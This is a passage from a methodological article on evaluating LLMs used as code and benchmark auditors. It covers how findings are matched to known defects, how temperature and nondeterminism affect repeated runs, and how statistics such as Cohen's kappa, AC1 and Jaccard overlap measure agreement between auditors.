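| Backend | Findings in 50 tasks | Issues found, exact matches only | Issues found, exact or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 (54.2%) | 19 (79.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 (50.0%) | 21 (87.5%) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 (45.8%) | 23 (95.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 (37.5%) | 14 (58.3%) |
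| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 (33.3%) | 14 (58.3%) |

Flash ranks third on exact matches and first when partial matches also count. Partial matches have some value, since a person who rereads the right sentence may spot the exact problem. But a model can easily get them by reporting many findings. Most of the known issues are omissions from the question, the category Flash reported most, so even a vague complaint about missing detail had a good chance of partially matching one. Because the judge considers each pair of finding and known issue separately, one broad finding can partially match all three issues in a question.

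To test how much the results depend on the judge, Tu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 247 pairs. They pooled the five backends, counting an issue as found if any backend matched it. When only exact matches counted, the pool found 20 of the 24 issues with Flash as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Sonnet. When partial matches also counted, it found 23, 24 and 23, respectively.

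These totals vary less between judges than the individual verdicts do. Across the three verdicts, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 between Flash and GPT-5.4, 0.70 between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, and 0.67 between Flash and Sonnet. Flash and Sonnet gave different verdicts on 20.6% of the pairs. On 15.8% of the pairs, one found at least a partial match and the other found none, so most of their disagreements were about whether the descriptions matched at all. Many of these disagreements do not affect the pooled total because an issue needs only one match among all five backends' findings. A comparison of two auditors uses fewer findings, so it could change more with the choice of judge.

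Tu and colleagues also checked by hand every exact match behind the figure of 20 and found none that was wrong, but this check does not rule out missed exact matches. All three judges were also auditors in the same study, and nobody tested whether a judge matches findings more readily when they are written in its own style.

Checking the pairs a judge rejects as well as those it accepts is more informative. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether models' explanations of security bugs matched the known root causes. Experts reviewed 200 accepted pairs and 200 rejected pairs. The judge was wrong on 1.5% of the accepted pairs and 9% of the rejected ones, so its mistakes were mostly missed matches. If those rates hold for all 4,560 of its judgments, the true number of matches is about 13% higher than the judge's count.

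People also disagree about whether two findings match. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a code review benchmark, had people and language models decide whether a review had identified each known issue. Kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across all pairs of raters, including pairs of humans.

### Right verdict, wrong defect

The most lenient scoring doesn't match findings at all and credits an auditor for calling a defective artifact defective, whatever reason it gives. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* compares this with root-cause matching on its set of acknowledged defects. Recall based on verdicts alone overstated true detection by up to 54 percentage points. Under root-cause matching, GPT-5.4 running in the Codex coding agent found between 35% and 60% of the defects, depending on the set of tasks.

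An auditor can recognize that code is vulnerable but misidentify the defect. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a C function reads past the end of a buffer in a call to `strncpy`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer following this report would probably repair the wrong line. Across ten other models, 30.3% of correct verdicts came with a wrong root cause. The gap between verdict and root-cause recall was widest for small models. With a basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's recall was above 80% for verdicts and below 10% for root causes.

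Verdicts can exaggerate agreement between auditors in the same way. If one auditor flags the C function because of `strncpy` and another because of `sprintf`, they agree that it is vulnerable but have no finding in common. The overlap that Ren and colleagues found among three models shows only that the models flagged the same solutions, not necessarily for the same defects.

### A matching procedure

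The first step, before anyone reads the lists, is to decide what counts as one defect, including which repair to imagine when the one-fix and split tests conflict. Reports that bundle several problems need to be split at this point. Otherwise a report that mentions two defects will match findings about either one, and a matcher that groups all connected findings will merge the two defects. Galea Curmi and Wilde split such reports into single claims, keep a link to the original report, and give each run credit for a defect at most once.

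The matcher's input should not reveal which model wrote a finding or include other irrelevant details that might sway the decision. BenchGuard's judge, for example, is given the auditor's confidence score, which has no bearing on whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. Putting all findings into one language and format would also avoid the difficulty in Song's experiment. *ATOBench* (2026), a test of agents that probe systems for security holes, uses two isolated matchers that each receive the reports under anonymous labels. Only if they disagree does a third model read the same material, and it resolves the disagreement rather than averaging their answers. The matchers also record separately whether a report mentions a known problem and what it concludes about that problem, since a report may mention a problem only to dismiss it.

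People should then check a random sample of both accepted and rejected pairs. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) reports that most code-review benchmarks that use a language model as judge do not report how well it agrees with human experts, and recommends measuring this on a separate set of expert-rated examples. Repeating the automatic step is a weaker safeguard. *From Static to Dynamic* had a language model identify the defects in each code review and merge duplicates three times, and discarded any task on which the results differed. This removes unstable cases, but it may also remove the defects that are hardest to match, and a model can make the same mistake three times.

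Researchers should publish their matching rule along with a strict score, which counts only exact root-cause matches, and a lenient score, which also counts partial matches. If two auditors rank in the opposite order on the two scores, as Flash and Opus do on BIXBench, the choice between them depends on whether a person will follow up the vague findings.

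## Temperature, repeated runs and reproducibility

An auditor can return different lists of findings when it is run twice on the same artifact, so a single run of each of two auditors doesn't show how much of their disagreement comes from this run-to-run variation. Suppose that, under the chosen matching rule, two runs of model A share 60% of their findings, and a run of A shares 58% with a run of model B. Switching to B then changes the list only slightly more than running A again would.

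In real audits, two runs of the same model can differ almost as much as runs of two different models. In *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), several models judged the same suspicious places in a code library. One run of OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini covered 78% of the findings of the much more expensive GPT-5.5, while two runs of gpt-5-mini overlapped by 79%. Someone who ran each model only once would have seen two different lists and might have attributed the difference to the models. Disagreement between models should therefore be compared with how much one model's findings vary between runs, which takes at least two runs of that model to measure.

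### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. A low temperature magnifies the differences between logits, which raises the probability of the most likely token.

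If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 1, the likelier one has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1/T)).

| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the token with the highest logit.

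The chance that the model picks a less likely token at least once grows with the length of the text. If a review contains ten choices like this one, the model takes the likelier token in all ten 28% of the time at T = 0.5 and 4% of the time at T = 1. Most of the other reviews may differ only in wording. But every token depends on the ones before it, so an early difference can lead the model to open a different file or reach a different verdict.

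A low temperature makes a model's output more repeatable without making it more accurate. Suppose a single token determines whether a model labels a line as faulty, and at T = 1 the model has a 45% chance of labeling a certain faulty line as faulty and a 55% chance of labeling it as fine. At T = 0 it will miss the fault in every run, and its output won't show that the two probabilities were close.

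### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

At temperature 0 the same prompt should always produce the same text, but on shared servers it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) traces most of the variation to how busy the server is.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from the article, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive. For speed, the software splits long sums differently depending on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits at a busy time than at a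 quiet one. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest logit, the rounding can swap them, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

Thinking Machines attributes differences between repeated runs at temperature zero to the other requests in the batch, which the user doesn't control. In ordinary text generation, it reports, the same batch gives exactly the same result each time. It therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

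To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand texts were identical. The modified software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the faster of its two versions took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26. People who run an open-weight model themselves can accept the slowdown, but customers of a hosted model can't change the server's software.

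Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the 80 different texts do not make 80 different sets of claims. Audit reports can also word the same findings differently, so researchers should compare matched findings rather than wording. The Feynman experiment doesn't show how often findings change at temperature 0. Dong's Claude Sonnet 4.6 auditor, run at temperature 0, gave nearly identical results over eight readings, so findings may sometimes change little between runs.

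### Settings that developers have withdrawn

Researchers can no longer choose the temperature on recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. The same applies to top_p and top_k, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 has the same restrictions. On earlier models, according to the guide, temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". AWS's page *Claude Opus 4.7* includes the same warning and lists the model's launch date as April 16, 2026.

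BenchGuard ran its GPT and Claude auditors at temperature 0 and its Gemini auditors at 1. A repeat with Opus 4.7 or later would have to use Anthropic's default temperature for Claude and run each auditor several times to measure the variation.

A logged temperature may also be wrong. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, ignores sampling settings for Opus 4.7 without returning an error, so a researcher could record "temperature 0" for a run that used the default. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models.

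Effort, which controls how much a model thinks before and while it answers, is now one of the main settings left to the user, and its default varies between versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the default as medium, down from high in Opus 5. Opus 5.5 always thinks before answering, Opus 5 does so unless the user turns thinking off, and Opus 4.8 does so only if the user turns it on. A researcher who changes only the model's name in a request can therefore also change how long the auditing model thinks.

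### How much one model's lists vary

Tal and colleagues built Snyk VulnBench to measure repeatability. They ran their company's static analyser, a conventional rule-based tool, on ten small JavaScript web applications and used its 44 findings as the reference set. Five configurations of Claude, each a model at a particular effort level, then scanned every application five times with the same prompt, for a total of 250 runs. The table counts each distinct finding once per configuration.

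| Configuration | Matched findings | Matched, in all five runs | Unmatched findings | Unmatched, in one run only | Unmatched, in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 | 5 |
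| Total | 158 | 134 | 161 | 80 | 22 |

Of the findings that matched the reference set, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the unmatched findings, half appeared only once and 14% appeared every time. The real difference is probably smaller, because an unmatched finding must cite the same file and line to count as a repeat, while a matched one needs only the same type. Nobody has rescored the runs with one rule for both groups, so we don't know how much the different rules affect the result.

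The variation also depends heavily on the configuration. Opus 4.7 and the two Sonnet configurations produced 79 of the 80 one-off reports. The Opus 4.6 configurations reported little outside the reference set, and about half of those reports appeared in every run.

An auditor's overall score can hide changes in what it reports from run to run. Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort had the most one-off reports, yet the standard deviation of its F1 between runs was only 0.9 percentage points.

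Wu and colleagues repeated their scan more times and kept more of it fixed. Their system uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to find suspicious places in a code base, discards some with fixed checks, and has a language model judge the rest. They scanned an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library for Python, ten times with gpt-5-mini. The model received the same 8,115 candidates in the same 1,345 batches each time, so any differences between the resulting lists came from its judgments.

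The ten runs each reported a similar number of faulty locations, between 125 and 147, but not always the same ones. Together they reported 243 locations, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, one run found 55.3% of the 243, three runs combined found 75.8%, and five found 85.7%.

Even the ten-run total is probably incomplete. Wu and colleagues used Chao2, a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed, based on how many were seen only once or twice. They estimated that gpt-5-mini would eventually report about 302 locations. Three runs recover only about 61% of these.

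The model looks much more consistent by another measure from the same experiment, in which 93.1% of the candidates received the same verdict in all ten runs. But this figure includes candidates rejected all ten times, and the model rejected about 97% of the candidates in each run. Studies of repeatability should therefore report how many findings recur as well as how many verdicts do.

Verdicts that changed between runs tended to change together within a batch. The 509 candidates that the model called faulty in some runs and harmless in others came from just 153 batches. The correlation between verdicts was 0.71 within a batch and about zero between batches. The model seems to make something like one decision for a whole batch, so an auditor that judges twenty items in one call may give far fewer than twenty independent judgments.

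Repeated judgments within a single run can help show which findings are stable. The model sometimes judged the same location more than once in a run, for example because several rules had selected it. Among findings where more than one judgment called the location faulty, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of findings that rested on a single judgment.

These figures come from one library and one main configuration, and nobody confirmed that the reported locations are real vulnerabilities. Agreement between runs also depends on the harness. When Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow, its lists overlapped much less. That comparison is rough because the two systems report findings at different stages.

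*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* tested more models with fewer repeats. Six models looked for one known vulnerability in each of four WordPress plugins, using five prompts and three runs per prompt. The paper counts a combination of plugin and prompt as consistent if the model found the vulnerability in all three runs or in none. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent in 95% of the 20 combinations, GPT-5.4 in 85%, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 in 75% each, and two Qwen models in 50% each. One of these, Qwen 3.5, had mixed results in half of its combinations, but its detection rate was exactly 35% in every run because the detections gained and lost between runs cancelled out.

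### Repeatable findings can be wrong

Repeated failures raise a consistency score as much as repeated successes do. In the WordPress study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also had the most combinations in which it never found the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 was less consistent but had the highest detection rate, 63% compared with Gemini's 48%.

All six models failed on one plugin, Responsive Lightbox, in all 90 attempts. The plugin escapes user input, replacing characters that a browser could read as code, but then edits the escaped text in a way that can make it dangerous again. The models that examined this code concluded that the escaping made it safe. Because repeated failure counts as consistent, this plugin adds five consistent results to every model's score. On the other three plugins, Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent in 14 of 15 combinations and the Qwen models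 in only 5 of 15.

False alarms can be just as stable. One of Tal and colleagues' applications builds a database query from user input in an unsafe way, but the function that receives the query only prints it and returns an empty list, so an attacker has nothing to exploit. The five Claude configurations still reported an SQL injection there in all 25 runs.

All 25 runs also reported an SQL injection in another application that is probably real. The static analyser missed it, so it also counts as unmatched. If each configuration cited the same line every time, these two reports account for 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs. Both were equally repeatable, so a reviewer has to read the code to tell which one to fix.

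In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that one auditor consistently missed a defect that others caught. They used sixteen small research projects, each with code, logs and a written report, and seven of the projects were defective. In one, a script divided the errors for each segment of the data by the size of the whole data set, which corrupted every error figure in the report. Claude Sonnet approved this project in all six of its reviews, three with only the files and three with an added summary from the agent that had done the work. Claude Haiku caught the defect in all six of its reviews, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex caught it in all three that it completed.

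Sonnet gave the same verdict in every run on each of the sixteen projects, but it missed one of the seven defects every time. Haiku caught all seven in every run but was less consistent, because it raised three isolated false alarms. A researcher who chose the more consistent auditor would therefore have chosen the one that missed a defect. This finding rests on a single defect, one of only two in the study that arose naturally. All three auditors caught the five that Yang and colleagues had planted.

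### What another run can add

Suppose that one run finds a particular defect with probability p and that the runs are independent. A single run misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and k runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, three runs find the defect 87.5% of the time and five runs 96.9% of the time.

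Six or even fifteen misses cannot show that a model is unable to find a defect. By the same formula, if Sonnet had a 39% chance of catching the segment error in each review, it would still miss it in all six reviews about 5% of the time. Each model attempted Responsive Lightbox 15 times, and a model with an 18% chance of success per attempt would fail all 15 about 5% of the time.

Using an auditor's average recall as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates the recall of k runs if some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose an artifact has ten defects, and a run finds each of five easy ones with probability 0.9 and each of five hard ones with probability 0.1. The average recall is 0.5, so the formula predicts that three runs will find 87.5% of the defects. On average, three runs find 99.9% of the easy defects but only 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. For ten runs, the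 formula predicts 99.9%, but the true average is 82.6%.

For n defects with separate probabilities p_1 to p_n, the expected recall of k runs is

R_k = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i (1 − p_i)^k

For two or more runs, the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so its average over unequal probabilities is higher than its value at the average probability. The shortcut therefore underestimates the expected number of missed defects unless every defect is equally hard to find. If every run finds the same half of the defects and misses the rest, recall stays at 50% however many runs there are.

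The Pillow scan shows how large the error is. The middle column of the table applies the shortcut to the average run, which recovered 55.3% of the ten-run total. The last column gives the average that Wu and colleagues measured over different selections of runs.

| Runs | Predicted by the shortcut | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 91% | 76% |
| 5 | 98% | 86% |

The measured figures still overstate how well repetition works, because they reach 100% at ten runs by definition. Ten runs recover about 80% of the estimated 302 locations, while the shortcut would predict more than 99%.

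*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* reports the same problem on a larger scale. It tested 50 models on 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, running each model ten times on each vulnerability, for 25,000 trials. The results varied more than they would have if every trial had the same chance of success, so the study fitted a statistical model in which that chance varies. The strongest LLM would be expected to find 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities in one pass. Repeated scans with it would cost $41 for an 80% chance of finding at least 45, while a mixture of cheap models would reach the same target for under $1.

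These figures don't apply to ordinary code, because the study deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models find in some runs and miss in others. Such a sample can't show how common inconsistent detection is. It also makes repeated runs look more useful than they usually are, since ordinary code also contains defects that a given model always finds or never finds, and extra runs don't help with either.

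Repeated runs also cannot find a defect that never reaches the model. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and fixed. Wu and colleagues' rules and filters passed only five of them to gpt-5-mini, so no number of runs could have found the other 16. Repetition helped a good deal with the five, since a typical run reported one of them and the ten runs together reported four.

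False alarms accumulate across runs in the same way. One that an auditor raises in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. A researcher deciding how many runs to do should therefore plot how many confirmed defects and how many false alarms each extra run adds, instead of extrapolating from average recall. Publishing how many runs reported each finding also helps, since it shows whether an average recall of 50% comes from many defects that are each found only some of the time or from a mixture of defects that are found every time and defects that are always missed.

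### What to record for each run

Other researchers can only separate a model's own variation from changes in the set-up if the records are complete. For each run, they should include:

- The exact model version, the date, and the service that handled the request. In the WordPress study, subscription limits spread the runs over several weeks, and its authors could not tell whether this affected the results.
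- Every setting, including temperature, effort and thinking, even where the researcher left it at the default. The record should also say whether the service applied the setting, rejected it or ignored it.
- The full prompt, the tools and the version of the harness, along with the way the harness grouped items into calls. The Pillow scan shows that verdicts within one call can change together.
- A cryptographic hash of the artifact's files, which changes if anyone alters them. Yang and colleagues used hashes to make sure that every auditor reviewed the same files.
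- Failed, incomplete and repeated runs, kept apart from runs that found nothing. Of the 48 reviews with a summary that Yang and colleagues planned for Codex, 43 failed because of a usage limit. Had they counted these as clean verdicts, Codex would have seemed to miss most of the defects.
- The raw output and the list of matched findings, so that someone else can apply a different matching rule.

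## Measuring agreement between auditors

How to measure agreement depends on what the auditors return. If they give yes-or-no verdicts on the same items, such as 100 benchmark tasks, each item falls into one of four groups: both auditors flag it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. If they write open-ended lists of findings, nobody can count the last group, because it consists of faults that neither auditor reported.

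People who test software for usability problems have the same difficulty. In *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Lewis and Sauro distinguish classification, in which evaluators work on fixed items, from discovery, in which they produce open lists. They recommend kappa for classification and a measure identical to Jaccard overlap for discovery.

### Verdicts on fixed items

Let a be the number of items that both auditors flag, b the number that only A flags, c the number that only B flags, d the number that neither flags, and n the total. Raw agreement is the share of items with matching verdicts:

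P_o = (a + d) / n

The percentage of items on which two auditors agree can be high even if they rarely flag the same ones. If each flags 15% of the items, they can disagree on at most 30%, so they agree on at least 70%, as Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A flags a share p_A of the items and B a share p_B, two unrelated auditors with those rates would agree on a share

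P_e = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

and kappa is the part of the remaining agreement that the auditors achieve:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different correction, AC1. With p as the average of the two flagging rates, it is

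AC1 = (P_o − P_g) / (1 − P_g), where P_g = 2p(1 − p)

Jaccard overlap ignores the items that neither auditor flagged:

J = a / (a + b + c)

Suppose two auditors each flag 5 of 100 tasks, with 2 in common. They disagree on 6 tasks, so raw agreement is 94%. Auditors who flagged tasks independently at the same rate would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, by chance, so kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or 0.37. If each auditor instead flags 50 tasks, with 47 in common, they still disagree on 6, but chance agreement is only 50%.

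| Measure | 5 flagged each, 2 shared | 50 flagged each, 47 shared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% | How often the two verdicts match |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | How far matching exceeds that of unrelated auditors with the same flagging rates |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | How far matching exceeds Gwet's estimate of lucky guesses |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.25 | 0.89 | How many of the tasks that anyone flagged have two flags |

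Raw agreement measures how often switching auditors would change a verdict, while Jaccard overlap and kappa measure whether the auditors flag the same tasks as defective. In the first case, the auditors flag eight different tasks between them and agree on only two.

With so few flags, one task can greatly change kappa and Jaccard overlap. If both auditors flagged three of the same tasks instead of two, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.58 and Jaccard overlap from 0.25 to 0.43, while AC1 would rise only from 0.93 to 0.96. Publishing the four counts lets readers see this effect and calculate any of the measures.

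### The dispute over rare defects

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa should be low when raw agreement is high. Gwet gives an example in which two raters sort 125 people into a common and a rare category. They agree on 118 people, so raw agreement is 94.4%. Yet Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa that uses the two raters' average flagging rate, is −0.03. Gwet considers this a paradox because one would expect such raters to be reliable.

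Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because its formula treats every verdict as a possible guess, whereas raters guess only when they are unsure. AC1 estimates the share of items on which at least one rater guesses as 4p(1 − p), which is largest when raters split the items evenly between the categories. It then assumes that these guesses produce agreement half the time, which gives a chance agreement of 2p(1 − p).

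Vach and Gerke object that 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two unrelated raters with the same flagging rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it can be close to 1 even if the raters' verdicts are unrelated. They are also unpersuaded by Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because Gwet measures bias against a "true" reliability defined within the same model of guessing.

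The example with 5 flags per auditor supports their objection. Auditors who each chose five tasks at random would agree on 90.5% of the tasks on average, which gives an AC1 of 0.90. If they flagged no task in common, AC1 would still be 0.89, while kappa would be −0.05. An AC1 of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that the auditors find the same defects. In Gwet's own example, the raters put seven people in the rare category between them and did not agree on any. If that category were "defective", a value near zero would fairly summarize their agreement.

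Kappa has a real drawback, however, because it depends on how common defects are. Suppose two auditors are each right about 95% of defective artifacts and 95% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of artifacts however many are defective, but by Gwet's formula their kappa falls as defects become rarer:

| Share of artifacts that are defective | Raw agreement | Kappa |
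|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 |

A lower kappa on one benchmark than on another may therefore mean only that the first has fewer defects. Kappa also depends on how researchers choose the sample. For their comparison with human experts, Ren and colleagues chose 107 solutions that an auditor had flagged and 193 that it had passed, because a random sample would have contained too few shortcuts. The auditor's kappa with the experts was 0.42 on this sample and would probably be different on a random one.

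Many papers describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries are arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Vach and Gerke warn against using the scale for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa for the same verdicts.

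### Three or more auditors

Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to any number of auditors. For each artifact, it takes the share of pairs of auditors that agree. If r auditors examine artifact i and f_i of them flag it, that share is

A_i = [f_i(f_i − 1) + (r − f_i)(r − f_i − 1)] / [r(r − 1)]

With three auditors, A_i, the share of auditor pairs that agree on artifact i, is 1 if the verdicts are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one. P_o is the average of A_i over all artifacts. If p is the share of all verdicts that are flags, then P_e = p² + (1 − p)², and kappa is still (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

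For two auditors, Fleiss' kappa can differ slightly from Cohen's because Fleiss' uses the auditors' average flagging rate instead of each auditor's own. Cohen's kappa is higher whenever the two rates differ. *The Kappa Statistic*, by Di Eugenio and Glass, discusses this choice and its consequences for researchers who label text.

For example, the three auditors that looked for shortcuts in science solutions were unanimous on 221 of 295 solutions and split on the other 74, according to counts that fit the percentages published by Ren and colleagues. P_o is therefore 83.3%. Flags made up 32.9% of all verdicts, so P_e is 55.9% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.62, which matches the published value.

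Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

If every auditor judges every artifact, D_o is the share of verdict pairs on the same artifact that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if one drew pairs at random from all the verdicts. With N verdicts, of which N₁ are flags and N₀ are not,

D_e = 2N₁N₀ / [N(N − 1)]

In the example with 5 flags per auditor, N is 200, N₁ is 10 and N₀ is 190, so D_e is 0.0955. D_o is 0.06, which gives an alpha of 0.37, the same as kappa after rounding. The documentation of GATE, a text annotation toolkit, describes the difference between alpha and kappa as slight for unordered categories.

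Alpha is more useful when some verdicts are missing, as happened in VeriLoop when a usage limit stopped most of one auditor's reviews. It can use every artifact that has at least two verdicts. Unlike ordinary kappa, it can also treat a disagreement between "low" and "high" severity as worse than one between "low" and "medium".

### How strictness limits kappa

Two auditors with different flagging rates cannot reach a kappa of 1, since some disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose the more lenient auditor flags a share p of the artifacts and the stricter one a larger share q. They agree most if the stricter auditor flags everything that the lenient one does. Even then they disagree on q − p of the artifacts, so raw agreement is at most 1 − (q − p). Putting this into the formula for kappa gives

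κ_max = 2p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% of the solutions (p) and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% (q). Since p(1 − q) is 0.138 and q(1 − p) is 0.344, kappa cannot exceed 0.277 / 0.483, or about 0.57. Even if GPT-5.2 flagged every solution that Claude did, their agreement would be only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Ren and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude, and 0.62 for all three auditors. The other values in the table, including all the ceilings, are calculated here from their published rates. Two are ranges because the published percentages don't determine each pair's overlap exactly.

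| Auditors | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.57 |
| All three (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Both pairs that include GPT-5.2 are close to the maximum kappa their rates allow, so their low kappa comes almost entirely from GPT-5.2's stricter threshold. Gemini and Claude have nearly equal rates, so differences in strictness explain almost none of their disagreement.

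Even though kappa has reached its ceiling, someone still has to decide about the 51 solutions that only GPT-5.2 flagged. If the auditors give confidence scores, researchers can keep just enough of the stricter auditor's most confident flags to match the other auditor's flag rate, then recalculate kappa. A large rise would confirm that the auditors differ mostly in their threshold for flagging.

### Open lists of findings

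Calculating kappa for two open lists requires d, the number of possible false complaints that neither auditor made. An auditor could make any number of false complaints about a program, so d has no natural value, and kappa can vary widely depending on the value a researcher chooses. Suppose two auditors each report five findings, two of which match, so a is 2 and b and c are both 3.

| Assumed number of faults that neither reported | Kappa |
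|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 |
| 12 | 0.20 |
| 92 | 0.37 |
| 992 | 0.40 |

Jaccard overlap is 2/8, or 0.25, in every row. As d grows, kappa approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is 0.40 here. *F-measure* (2025) demonstrates this with a short program. The limit equals the F1 that one auditor would get if the other's list were the reference set, so it gives the same information as Jaccard overlap on a different scale.

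Differences in list length reduce Jaccard overlap much as differences in strictness reduce kappa. If one list has s findings and a longer one has l, the overlap is at most s / l. On BIXBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 43 findings and Gemini 3.0 Flash reported 114, so their overlap could not exceed 38% even if Flash repeated everything Pro reported.

Song had two models review the plotting code for the paper's figures. Claude reported 15 issues and a model from another developer reported 6, with 4 in common. The overlap is 4 of 17 distinct issues, or 24%, and the maximum possible for lists of these lengths is 40%. Claude reported two thirds of the other model's issues, while the other model reported only 27% of Claude's. Publishing both shares shows whether a low overlap comes from different findings or from one list being much longer.

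An empty list of findings has zero overlap with any non-empty list, whatever the reason it is empty. When Song had three models audit two C libraries for security, one model returned nothing for the smaller library under two of the three prompts. The overlap between two empty lists is 0/0, so researchers also need to say how they treat that case.

The overlap also depends on which findings are counted. In the toy audit at the start, A reported eight findings and B fourteen, and they had four real defects in common. If none of their false findings match, the lists that a reader receives overlap by 4/18, or 22%. Counting only real defects gives 4/9, or 44%, which is the overlap in what the auditors can detect.

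Low overlap is also common among people. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that evaluators who examined the same interface with the same method reported very different problems. This was true for both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. MeasuringU's later tally of eleven controlled studies, in *Is What You See What You Get?*, gives an average of 48%. These figures are for usability problems in software, so they are only a rough guide to what to expect from models that audit code or benchmarks.

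### Overlap within and between models

The table compares Song's overlaps between models with overlaps between runs of one model. Each figure is an average over pairs of reviews of the same artifact. In a "fresh session", Claude saw only the artifact.

| Reviews compared | Average overlap | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh session: two runs | 52.2% | 90 |
| Claude, original conversation: two runs | 61.8% | 30 |
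| GPT-5.4: two runs | 59.3% | 84 |
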